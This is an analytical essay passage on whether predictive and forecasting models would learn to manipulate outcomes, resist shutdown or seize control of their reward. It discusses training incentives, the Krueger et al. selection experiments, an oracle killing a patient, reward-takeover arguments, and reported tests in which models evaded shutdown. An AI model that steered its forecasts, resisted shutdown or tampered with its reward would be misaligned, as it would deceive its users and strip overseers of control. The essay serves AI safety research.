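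In one test, networks predicted the results of eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes, for a simulated decision-maker. Hudson deliberately let the training procedure account for how a forecast changed the decision, so that the networks could learn manipulation. Without competition, the networks became very accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. When the networks competed under zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

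Zero-sum scoring also reduced manipulation that a network had already learned. The reduction was faster and larger than from just removing the incentive to manipulate, at least when the competing forecasts came from two slightly different versions of the network. The experiments used toy environments, and Hudson names tests on real data as the next step.

The proof assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities. Real advisers would know different things, which could bring the incentive back. An adviser that knew much more than its rivals about one action would expect to beat them whenever the decision-maker took it, so it would have a reason to make that action look attractive. Hudson's two slightly different forecasts didn't lead to dishonesty in the experiments, but they came from the same network, so neither was based on much information that the other lacked.

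The list of actions must also be detailed enough. Hudson's example is a professor who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants but not about the dishes. A forecast that lunch will be disappointing might lead the professor to order something cheap, so the forecast would again influence the outcome. Adding detail makes the list much longer, but the advisers can compare groups of actions and discard half of the remaining actions each time, so 1,024 options take about ten comparisons.

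Forecasts about actions not taken are less reliable because there is no outcome to check them against. The decision-maker can get honest forecasts for more actions by sometimes choosing at random among those that seem acceptable, though this means occasionally taking one that isn't the best.

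## Training methods that reward influence on the world

In the petrol example, a forecaster gets a better score by announcing a 17.6% chance of a shortage than by announcing the honest 40%. It doesn't follow that training would teach a network to steer like this, meaning to choose its output for the effect on the outcome. The network's forecasts would have to affect the outcomes that decide its score, and the training would also have to give the network credit for that effect. Training methods differ on both points:

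| Training method | Can forecasts change the outcomes behind the score? | Does training favour steering? |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over stored text | No | No |
| Repeated retraining on affected data | Yes | No |
| Keeping the version that scores best after release | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on past events | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning on future events, with published forecasts | Yes | Yes, unless it compares forecasts of the same event |

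### One pass over stored text

Under teacher forcing, a network gains nothing by trying to steer, because it receives the same stored words whatever it predicts. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson raise the possibility that a network trained this way would learn a good model of the world and learn to match its forecasts to its beliefs, without ever learning to choose a forecast for its effects.

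Stored text increasingly includes the output of earlier models, which gives those models some influence on later training. If one model fills websites with stock phrases, those websites will be easier for the next network trained on them to predict. But the lower loss changes only the newer network's parameters, not those of the model that wrote the phrases. It rewards the newer network for predicting the phrases, whoever wrote them. The newer network might pick up the older one's habits by imitation, but the loss wouldn't favour a habit of steering future text over any other habit in the text. This conclusion follows from how the training works, and experiments on successive models would test it better.

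### Retraining on data the model has affected

The 2026 survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes retraining as a cycle in which developers fit a model, its release changes the data, and they fit it again. Suppose the petrol forecaster first announces a 90% chance of a shortage. The true chance is 0.2 + 0.5q, where q is the announced chance, so here it is 65%. The developers see shortages in about 65% of cases and refit the forecaster to predict 65%, which changes the true chance again.

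| Round | Announced chance | True chance | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 65% | 0.874 |
| 2 | 65% | 52.5% | 0.725 |
| 3 | 52.5% | 46.25% | 0.698 |
| 4 | 46.25% | 43.1% | 0.686 |
| Limit | 40% | 40% | 0.673 |

Each round of retraining halves the forecast's distance to 40%, the honest fixed point. A steering forecaster would continue down to 17.6%, where the loss is lower, at 0.638 nats. Retraining would move its forecast back up to 40%, even though this increases the loss. Because the loss also falls in each round on the way down to 40%, a developer might wrongly suspect that the forecaster was learning to use its influence.

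The reason is that ordinary training treats each observed outcome as given. Write f(q) for the true chance and f′(q) for how fast it changes with the announcement. The slope of the expected log loss then has two parts:

slope = (q − f(q)) / (q(1 − q)) + f′(q) × ln((1 − q)/q)

The first part comes from the mismatch between the forecast and the true chance, and the second from the forecast's effect on the outcome. Ordinary training follows only the first part, which is zero at 40%. The second part is 0.203 there, so a lower forecast would still improve the score, but training doesn't use that part. At 17.6% the two parts are about −0.77 and +0.77 and cancel out, so a score-maximising forecaster would stop there. Treutlein and Hudson call the omission of the second part a "stop-gradient".

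Retraining can still go badly. Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. If the model predicts 90%, these patients get the care and their true chance falls to 20%, but if it then predicts 20%, they lose the care and the chance returns to 90%. No prediction matches the outcome it leads to, so retraining keeps moving the prediction back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that maximised its score would predict exactly 70%. The patients would then get no extra care and 90% of them would die, a worse result for them than the unstable predictor's useless forecasts.

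The same reasoning applies to Yitz's chatbot, which keeps training on its own conversations. Suppose it writes a pleasantry, and the user's reply is easy to predict. Training on the transcript adjusts the network to predict that reply better. It doesn't reward the pleasantry for leading to an easy reply, because the transcript is fixed before training uses it. So training on text that the system helped to shape rewards steering only if something also compares different outputs, or different versions of the chatbot, by what happened afterwards.

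### Keeping the version that scores best

Developers make such a comparison if they release several versions of a model and keep the one with the best score. If they tried two petrol forecasters in separate cities, one announcing 40% and the other 17.6%, the second would have the lower expected loss. They would therefore tend to keep it, even if they trained both on old data and never wanted a forecaster that influences what it predicts.

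The difference is only 0.035 nats per forecast, so each version would need about 1,700 independent forecasts before the gap was twice its standard error. The gap would be much easier to detect with the chatbots, since steering users towards pleasantries lowers the loss by about 1.28 nats per word.

Selection of this kind is a weak way to build a complicated strategy. Choosing one version out of 16 provides at most four bits of information per round, whereas ordinary training adjusts every parameter at every step. But selection can preserve a tendency to influence the world that arose by accident, and later rounds can strengthen it. Bengio and colleagues want to exclude this kind of selection from the training of their Scientist AI.

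### The experiments of Krueger, Maharaj and Leike

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that selection can produce this behaviour in very small systems. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. An incentive to cause such a change is "hidden" if the algorithm learns as though the incentive weren't there. They wanted to find out which training methods keep it hidden.

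In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers and is scored on its squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. The first number always varies, but the second varies only when a hidden switch is on. Guessing above 0.5 for the first number turns the switch off for the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected error now, but stops the second number from varying on the next step. A learner fails the test if it accepts the larger error now to reduce the error on the next step.

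The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. The researchers set the learner to count only its current reward, so it should defect every time, and it passes the test if it does. A learner that cooperates gives up reward now to improve its situation later, which is the trade described in link B.

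Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Scoring stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often failed. In the prisoner's dilemma, run with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, learners failed only when the population was large enough and the interval between replacements was short enough.

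Strangely, learners failed even when selection took place after every step and used only the latest reward. The researchers explain that a learner's current move gives information about its previous one. A learner that has been cooperating gets 0, while one that has been defecting gets −0.5, so a single reward is often enough to identify the cooperators. Optimising for rewards further ahead can also cause failure. When the researchers replaced selection with an outer learning process that maximised the total reward over each interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step.

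They also got failures without any selection, using Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of the reward for each action. It gave future rewards no weight, yet in 10 of 30 runs it mostly cooperated. Because the algorithm usually repeats its last move, most of its experience of cooperating comes just after cooperating, when the reward is 0, and most of its experience of defecting comes just after defecting, when the reward is −0.5. This makes cooperation look better than it is. The result needed a contrived start, with a made-up memory of a bad result from defecting and a first round that treated the previous move as cooperation. Without such a start, the algorithm always learned to defect. Still, the result shows that giving future rewards no weight doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will behave myopically.

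The third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender predicted which article a user would click. Showing a user an article made that type of user more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time and repeated the experiment 20 times, with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps.

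Recommenders trained with selection became accurate sooner, but they also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with selection had changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it, while below 60% they had changed their users less. The simulation was designed so that recommendations change users, so the finding is about how much selection adds to that change.

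The proposed remedy, "context swapping", moves the learners between several copies of the environment. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the first no longer gains an advantage over its rivals. This reduced failures in the first two tests to near the level seen in ordinary training, although populations of ten with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also stopped Q-learning from ever settling on mostly cooperating.

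Context swapping didn't work on the news site. It had no significant effect on how much the users changed under selection, and it slowed learning without selection. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit that setting, because the copies of the site become different over time and the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another. The method would be even harder to apply to a public forecaster, because there is no second economy to move the forecaster to.

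Evan Hubinger has written code to replicate parts of the prisoner's dilemma experiment. The learners in these tests were tiny (in the prisoner's dilemma, the whole policy is one adjustable number), so we can't infer much from the results about how often a large language model would steer. But they show that adding a selection step can reward influence even when the developers leave the score unchanged.

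### Reinforcement learning on forecasts

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast real events, usually with the Brier score as the reward. A forecast can't change an event that is already over, so training on past events doesn't reward steering them, even though reinforcement learning rewards whatever leads to a good result. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward for which the average reinforcement-learning update is exactly half the update from ordinary training on the Brier score. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents on resolved questions, proves under its assumptions that the policies with the highest training reward are also the best forecasters.

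In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used this method on a 14-billion-parameter model that had already had post-training. They combined 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket with 100,000 synthetic ones and gave the model news headlines from before each forecast date. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market's own prices. They also calculated what the model would have earned from hypothetical bets, which couldn't move the market.

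Some of the training runs produced failures that could look like steering. One version put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and often said exactly 0 or 1. A score-maximising forecaster also tends towards extreme answers when it can influence events, but this one couldn't. Turtel and colleagues blame a training step that rescales the rewards for each question and so shrinks the large penalties for confident mistakes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats such extreme forecasts as a sign that the model isn't searching and reasoning properly.

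The incentives change if the event is still in the future and people act on the forecast. Suppose the petrol forecaster announces 30% on some days and 50% on others, and the true chances are then 35% and 45%. Both forecasts are wrong by five points, but the expected Brier penalty is 0.23 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so reinforcement learning would shift the forecaster towards announcing 30%. In this example, the forecasts would keep falling until they reached 0%. Treutlein and Hudson point out more generally that such methods, including Q-learning over possible forecasts, optimise for the answer with the best score, whereas ordinary retraining leads to a fixed point.

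Whether this training rewards steering depends on the details of the method. One version that Turtel and colleagues tried draws four forecasts for each question and subtracts the group's average score from each score. If a live system published one of the four at random and scored them all against the same event, all four scores would rise if the outcome became more predictable, and the subtraction would cancel that rise. In the petrol example, this training would settle at the honest 40%, for much the same reason that Hudson's competition between advisers works. Turtel and colleagues' most accurate version instead subtracts a learned estimate of the score, which could leave the reward for steering in place.

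*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) comes closest to the risky setting. Its system collects questions from 72 websites every day and keeps about 500. Each evening, a language model searches the web and forecasts events due by the next day. The following evening, the system looks up the results and uses them to update the model. Three open models improved in accuracy and calibration over successive rounds. Han and colleagues believe it is the first open system in which agents learn from the outcomes of their own predictions about the future.

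This training meets one of the conditions for steering, since the events haven't happened yet. But one of the sample questions is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F, and a forecast stored in a file until the result is known can't change the weather. No published experiment appears to show a language model trained this way steering the events it forecasts. This is only weak evidence that such a model wouldn't steer them, because existing systems give it little or no opportunity to do so.

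More capable agents might be able to influence events without anyone reading their forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that reinforcement learning can change a model's intermediate actions as well as its final answer. If those actions included posting messages or placing trades, a reward for a correct forecast would also reward any action that helped make the forecast come true. Some developers instead score the research behind a forecast against a written rubric. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) favours rubrics because rewards based only on outcomes are sparse and may reinforce shortcuts. A rubric score that doesn't depend on the outcome would also give the model no reason to influence that outcome, although the model might learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly.

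### How a predictor could learn to steer by accident

Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor might come to exploit its influence even if nobody deliberately trains it to:

1. The model searches through possible predictions and chooses one by its expected score, either because developers built it that way or because it learned to.
2. Something other than gradient descent selects among models, such as population-based training or economic competition.
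3. The model trains only on historical data, and developers then use it where it knows that it can influence the outcome.
4. Developers produce powerful models by some process that doesn't rely on gradients.

The first depends on the network having something like an accuracy goal, which is link A. Krueger and colleagues found experimental support for the second, and economic competition could act similarly if customers kept buying from whichever forecaster had the best record.

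The third is the most relevant to a pure next-word predictor, because a network trained on stored text would get the same training score whether its goal was to give the true probabilities or to keep the loss low. If it ended up with the second goal, the reason would be something other than a better score, such as that goal being simpler to learn.

*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a forum post by one of the researchers behind the 2020 experiments, proposes giving the prisoner's dilemma test to language models. It predicts that next-word training will produce a model that ignores the consequences of its outputs, but says an inner optimizer could change this. The test was designed for learning algorithms, which receive a reward, and it isn't clear how to tell a finished model what to maximise. A model might also cooperate just because it is imitating people who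 think ahead. One suggestion in the discussion is to run the test in an invented language, different enough from the training text that imitation would be an unlikely explanation.

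## Whether a predictor would resist interference and harm people

Suppose that a predictor has an accuracy goal. Link D is the claim that it would then protect its predictions from people, who might switch it off or retrain it, and would harm them in the process.

The usual reason to expect a predictor to resist interference and harm people is that some things help with almost any aim. A mountaineer and a novelist, for example, both need to stay alive and could both use some money. Theorists call these instrumental goals, because an agent seeks them for the sake of something else. Bostrom argued in 2012 that certain instrumental goals improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Staying switched on is the standard example, since a machine that is off can't pursue its goal.

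Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this idea does not show that a machine would resist shutdown, for two reasons. First, the system may have another goal, such as respecting what people want, that outweighs its interest in staying on. Second, resistance matters most when the system's actions would lead to a catastrophe, which would defeat many of the goals that staying on was supposed to serve.

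The first gap is easy to close for a system that cares only about accuracy, but the second is harder. If the system predicts what people write, killing everyone would leave it with nothing to predict, and whether that would count as a loss depends on how it scores its predictions.

### What resistance would require

A predictor would have a reason to resist only if it met four conditions:

- Its goal outlasts the current answer.
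- It represents itself as a machine that people can switch off or alter.
- Its outputs can prevent them from doing so.
- Preventing them would improve its accuracy, by its own measure, by more than the attempt costs.

The first condition is link B, and a long-term goal brings no benefit under teacher forcing. For the second, as with Model M, the system would have to connect its own outputs with one particular machine on Earth, which takes more than knowing some facts about data centres.

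The third condition is hard for a next-word predictor to meet, because it only produces probabilities. To plead with an engineer, it would have to give high probabilities to the words of a plea, whatever text it was continuing, which would usually make its predictions less accurate. Resistance would also work only if someone read the plea or ran the code that the system wrote.

### What a predictor loses when someone switches it off

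Log loss is a penalty, and a system that is off receives none. But a developer could also write the score as a credit for beating a random guess. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random guess has a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.82 nats, so a prediction with a loss of 1.39 nats would receive a credit of 9.43. Training on either score adjusts the network's parameters in exactly the same way, because the 10.82 is a constant. We therefore can't tell from training whether a network with a long-term goal has learned to avoid penalties or to collect credits.

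The two goals have opposite implications for shutdown. Thorstad sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent plans ahead and has no preference about tampering with the button for its own sake. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what would happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what would happen after one.

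Suppose the system has 1,000 words left to predict, at a loss of 1.39 nats each. If it does nothing, there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the button. The system can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. All these figures are invented. The table gives the system's expected future score in nats.

| What the system cares about | Causes a press | Leaves the button alone | Prevents a press |
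|---|---|---|---|
| Total penalty (lower is better) | 139 | 695 | 1,251 |
| Total credit (higher is better) | 943 | 4,715 | 8,487 |
| Only the present word | No difference | No difference | No difference |

A predictor whose only goal is to predict the present word loses nothing if someone later switches it off or retrains it. It has no reason to distort its prediction to plead against either, because doing so would worsen its present score and bring no later benefit.

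A predictor whose score is the total of the credits it collects over its whole future has a strong reason to resist interference. Suppose it could write a 50-word plea that lowered its score by 3 nats per word but had a one in a thousand chance of keeping it running for another million words. It would lose 150 nats and gain an expected 9,430. A system that looks far enough ahead should try even plans that are unlikely to work, so most of the danger comes from link B.

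Retraining often makes predictions more accurate, and a system that cared about its successors' accuracy would welcome that. But it would object to retraining that made it more polite at the expense of accuracy, or that gave it a different goal.

A predictor that minimised its total penalty would do best if people switched it off, but it could still harm them. It would also benefit from staying off, so it might take drastic steps to stop anyone from switching it on again. If it minimised its average penalty instead, it would do better by continuing when the coming words looked easier than its average so far, and by stopping when they looked harder.

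A predictor that cares about the score recorded in the file has a further reason to interfere, because people could correct the file. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes this argument about an agent that cares about its reward. Overwriting the memory that holds the reward might not be enough, since the operators could notice. The agent would also need electricity and spare parts for as long as it wanted rewards, so it might try to control much of the economy that supplies them. Even the possibility of tampering later gives it a reason to stay switched on and hide its plans now.

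Log loss limits how much a predictor can gain by falsifying its score for one word. A predictor that expects a penalty of 1.39 nats can save at most 1.39 nats by changing the recorded penalty to zero, unless it can also record a negative number. A predictor with a long-term goal could make such a saving on every future word, and would have to guard the score file throughout. A predictor whose goal covered only the recorded score for the present word might still falsify that score, but would have no reason to stop someone from correcting it the next day, when that word was no longer the present one.

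### Killing the patient

An old example from forum discussions shows how an accuracy goal might lead to murder. Someone gives an oracle a patient's data and asks about the patient's medical status. The oracle can give an answer that is 90% reliable. If it could escape and kill the patient, it could give an answer that was certain to be right, which it would prefer to the less reliable one.

Killing the patient reduces the expected log loss from 0.325 nats to zero. But this works only if accuracy means low loss on events that happen after the question, whatever causes them. If the question is about the patient's condition when it is asked, a later murder doesn't help. It also doesn't help if the score is the KL divergence, because an honest forecast of 90% already has a divergence of zero. An oracle that aimed only at calibration would already meet its goal if nine out of ten such patients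 survived. A predictor that aimed at low loss on stored medical records would gain nothing from the killing, because the records already exist.

Someone in the discussion made a similar point about a superintelligent route planner that might hypnotise its user into opening a fast-food restaurant at home. This would help if the planner's goal were to minimise the distance to any restaurant that existed when the user arrived, but not if the goal covered only restaurants that existed when the user asked.

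The oracle could commit the murder even if its only goal was to get this one forecast right and that goal ended once it answered, as long as later events decide whether the forecast was correct. It might not resist being switched off, provided the patient still died. Link C can therefore be enough for serious harm, even if the oracle never resists interference.

The oracle would still need some way to kill the patient. If it can only answer questions, it would have to act through a reader, for example by recommending a lethal treatment. Other participants objected that predicting what will happen is different from searching for an answer that makes the future easy to predict, and that somebody would have to add that search. Training might produce it by accident, though ordinary training on stored text doesn't reward it.

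### Taking control of the reward

Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne made a more careful argument for takeover in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). It concerns reinforcement-learning agents, which choose actions to get as much reward as possible over the long term. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the argument with an agent that gets a reward when its camera detects a human smile:

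1. The agent has to work out what causes its reward. It might be people's smiles, or it might be the state of the camera's sensor.
2. An advanced agent will consider both possibilities and test them, for instance by gluing a photograph of a smiling person to the camera.
3. The reward arrives, so the agent learns that it can get reward without making anyone smile.
4. It then protects the photograph, and may eliminate anyone who could remove it.
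5. It can always make the camera a little safer by using more energy, even against something as unlikely as a comet. Eventually it leaves too little energy for people to grow food.

The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The table applies them to a next-word predictor trained only on stored text.

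| Assumption | Does it hold for the predictor? |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as people do | Perhaps for the world in general, but it never observes a reward whose source it could investigate |
| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | No, since it can't choose its text or run experiments |
| 3. It has no strong bias against the idea that its goal concerns the physical signal | Doubtful |
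| 4. It can cheaply test whether its goal concerns the signal or what the signal stands for | No |
| 5. With a rich enough choice of actions, it can probably do anything that theory can't rule out | Not in training, but possibly once people act on its outputs |
| 6. It can beat a weaker agent in a contest that it is possible to win | Yes, if it is capable enough and tries to win |

The predictor also fails a condition that comes before all six, because the argument is about agents that plan over the long term.

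Cohen defends the first assumption by imagining an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the rewards from its early attempts to work out what each game rewards. A next-word predictor in training never does anything like this, because the loss isn't one of its inputs.

On the third assumption, Cohen accepts that an agent that had only played chess might well believe that the world is a chessboard and that reward comes from winning. It would have little reason to consider a memory cell in a computer on Earth. He doesn't expect this to protect us from more useful agents, partly because developers will probably build them on pre-trained models of the world. A language model also has a detailed picture of the world, so it is a harder case than the chess player. But unlike an agent that acts in the world, a next-word predictor in training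 never sees its outputs affect anything. Cohen and Hutter rely on this difference to argue that a predictor's attention director would favour Model N.

The fourth assumption fails most clearly. Cohen writes that myopia casts serious doubt on it, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time a short-sighted agent cares about, and that an agent that has stopped learning can't carry out the experiments. A frozen next-word predictor has stopped learning in this sense, although it can still pick up information from its prompt.

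The figure in the essay's title covers AI in general and mostly reflects the danger from long-term agents. Cohen mentions the separate worry that a system trained only to predict might deliberately make a mistake at a critical moment, but leaves it for another time. He and Hutter addressed it in their defence of imitation.

According to the essay, a system that accepts shutdown could still be dangerous. Suppose developers build an agent that plans as if nobody could ever press its off switch. It won't try to stop anyone from pressing it. But it might start a second program to protect its reward, and that program would keep running after someone switched off the agent. A long-term predictor could do the same if it could get code running elsewhere.

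### Minds in dark rooms

Neuroscientists and philosophers have had a related argument about brains. According to Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act to keep their surprise low, both by improving their predictions and by changing the world to fit them. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's objection that the best way to avoid surprise would be to stay in a dark room forever. People don't live like that, so there must be more to life than reducing surprise.

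Friston discussed this "dark room problem" with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark. The usual reply is that surprise depends on what a creature expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how unpredictable a situation is in itself from how surprising it is under a particular model. Animals have evolved to expect things such as having enough food and water, so most of them would find it very surprising to be stuck in a dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not.

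Suppose an animal's built-in model gives "fed" a probability of 0.95 and "hungry" 0.05. In the dark room it is always hungry, so its surprise is −ln 0.05, or 3.00 nats, each time it checks. Outside, it is fed 90% of the time, and its surprise averages 0.35 nats. So the animal leaves the room, even though its hunger there is perfectly predictable.

This reply doesn't work as well for a language model. The animal's expectation of food stays fixed however long it goes hungry, but a language model adjusts its predictions to the text it receives. After a page of nothing but the word "dark", it will give "dark" a probability close to one, and its loss will be close to zero. If such a model did aim at a low loss, it could achieve that with repetitive text like this, which is its equivalent of a dark room.

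A dark room would also be much easier to get than control over humanity, since the system would only need dull input. But for a system that cared about its long-term score, the hard part would be keeping the room dark, because people might want to give it something more useful to read. The system would then again have a reason to guard the room, much like the agent with the photograph on its camera.

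### The weak link from action to perception

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) apply the same theory of the brain to language models. They argue that a language model's outputs can be thought of as actions because they affect the world, so the model is less passive than it looks. People put its text on websites, carry out its plans, feed its answers into other software and pick up ideas from it. Some of the results end up in the text that later models train on.

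What the model lacks is a quick way to perceive these results. An animal acts and sees what happens almost immediately, whereas developers trained a new generation of language model only about once a year when the paper appeared. Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways in which this gap might close, starting with the loosest:

- Developers train the next model on web pages that contain the current model's writing.
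- They use conversations with users to fine-tune later versions of the same model.
- They update the model continuously from its outputs and people's replies.

They expect a tighter loop to make models more aware of themselves, which is relevant to the second condition for resistance. They compare the model to a person who sees only the feeds from dozens of security cameras and must work out which figure is them. Knowing their own hair colour would help, but waving a hand and seeing which figure moved would help more. In ordinary use, a language model can't easily run a test like this, because its own words become part of the same input as everyone else's.

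Kulveit and colleagues also predict that closing the gap would lead models to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents. That doesn't follow from the feedback alone, because the theory assumes that brains choose actions to reduce surprise, whereas retraining doesn't reward a model for having made its data predictable. Closing the gap would still remove some of the protection that comes from ignorance, which would matter if another training step selected for influence.

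### Would a good imitator take over the world?

Cohen and Hutter's simplest argument that an imitator wouldn't take over avoids most of these questions about goals. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that gained control and then let everyone die would be easy to tell apart from a human on both counts. Training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from people, so a very good one shouldn't do this. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who claims otherwise needs an especially rigorous argument.

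This argument is good for situations like those in the training text, but nobody in the text was ever in a position to take over the world. Critics point out that plenty of people want wealth and power, and that people may have failed to seize total control because they weren't able to. Defenders reply that most people care less about gaining more money or power as they get more of it, and that people usually gain power gradually. Both sides are guessing what people would do with abilities that nobody has had, and training can't correct a network's predictions for situations that never come up.

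Cohen and Hutter partly answer one of the arguments for danger. They argue that a network that imitated people in nearly every context but pursued some goal without limit in a few special ones would need a strangely complicated model of its data. Training should favour something simpler, which makes a sudden switch of this kind less likely. But their argument doesn't establish what a network will do when its input is unlike anything a person has ever faced.

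The argument also doesn't rule out lesser harms. People lie, steal and occasionally kill, so an accurate imitator would sometimes produce words that help do these things. Many people would resist someone who tried to kill them, and a network might imitate that resistance when its prompt describes an AI facing shutdown.

The argument is even weaker if the network has an accuracy goal. Such a network would imitate people during training because imitation gets a good score. Having imitated people well in the past wouldn't prevent it from doing something else later if that got a better score. The argument is therefore mostly a reason to doubt that training produces such a goal, not a reason to trust a system that already has one.

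### Evidence from agents with further training

Some AI systems already resist shutdown in tests. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found a way to continue at least 88% of the time. When told to allow the shutdown, the two OpenAI models almost never resisted, but Grok 4 still did in 72% of cases.

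These models may only have been trying to finish their task. Thorstad notes that the researchers had told them to complete it, and that a shutdown seemed only to interrupt it. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to shut down. The experiment also involved no serious harm to people.

All these models had been through post-training, so the tests don't show that next-word training produces resistance. If a base model wrote a plea for its life, the plea would also be hard to interpret, because the model might just be continuing a story about a frightened robot. A harmless base model wouldn't guarantee a harmless agent either. Cohen and colleagues show that keeping an agent close to its base model's predictions can fail to restrain it reliably once the agent is advanced enough.

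## Other goals a predictor could contain

A predictor without an accuracy goal could still cause harm. Paul Christiano has listed five ways in which a language model could start to behave as if it were pursuing something:

- It imitates an agent, such as a person, who has goals.
- People ask it which actions would have led to a result they want, with prompts like "At 8 pm X happened, because at 7 pm".
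- It does some goal-directed reasoning internally because this improves its predictions, and the reasoning carries over to new situations in unexpected ways.
- Developers fine-tune it with reinforcement learning to accomplish something.
- A surrounding program uses it to forecast the results of many possible actions and then picks one.

Christiano thinks imitation is the most common of these and is fairly safe if the model imitates someone well-meaning. Internal reasoning is the most speculative, but it worries him most because a network with its own goal might pass safety tests just to avoid interference.

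### Predicting people and characters who have goals

The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by a writer called janus, distinguishes a language model from the characters that appear in its text. The network is a bit like the laws of physics, which apply equally to everything. The characters can have goals even if the network has none. For example, if a prompt contains the first half of a blackmailer's letter, a good predictor will continue with the threats.

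This can do damage even if all four links in the argument about accuracy fail, as long as a person or program acts on the text. In a chat window, the threats are only text, but software that sends the model's output as emails or runs it as commands would carry out the blackmailer's plan.

Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that a system trained to imitate people could become more capable than they are, because predicting a text can take more ability than writing it did. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Whoever wrote "2021, 43, 47" could start with 43 and 47 and multiply them. The predictor receives 2021 first and has to factor it, which is much harder when the numbers are long. But a predictor with more ability than the writer would still produce what the writer would have written,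 including a bad chess player's bad moves.

Cohen and Hutter use this limit to answer the "character destiny" argument, which they draw from a story by Gwern Branwen. In this argument, a model comes to treat its own recent output as the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and it takes over the world because that is how such stories usually go. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model has no reason to adopt this explanation unless somebody deliberately prompts it with such a story, because the true explanation is that people on Earth wrote the text. Even then, they argue, the model will predict what a human author would write next. Human authors can describe a fictional takeover but don't know how to take over the real world, so the story won't contain a plan that works.

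This is a good answer to the claim that fiction would lead to human extinction. It is a much weaker answer to the claim that fiction would lead to smaller crimes, because many novelists could write an effective blackmail letter.

Cohen and Hutter also reply to Yudkowsky's "rational subroutine" argument. To predict a person who is planning, a network needs some ability to plan, and Yudkowsky argues that this internal planner would find that controlling humanity is the best way to achieve its goal. Cohen and Hutter respond that people plan a bit lazily, so predicting them doesn't require a planner that would use every resource in reach. Their more basic objection is that a planning routine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what those actions do, and returns a plan without carrying it out. If the goal is to manufacture computers and the actions are keystrokes that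 send emails and operate a bank account, the routine returns a list of keystrokes, and no computers get made unless something types them.

Nothing inside a bare predictor carries out the plan. The network only uses it to work out what the person would write next. The argument would need some reason for the routine to plan changes to the computer's own memory, where producing the plan would also carry it out, and predicting people provides no such reason. However, developers do connect the output of language models to email accounts and command lines. The plan then takes effect through the connection they built, and the goal behind it is that of the person the network is predicting.

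### Predicting text that another AI wrote

If the network is predicting what a machine would write, it is no longer limited to what human authors know. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and his co-authors, examines this case. Suppose people ask a predictor for a document that hardly any human could write, such as a full solution to a problem no expert has solved. The predictor has to estimate who would have written it.

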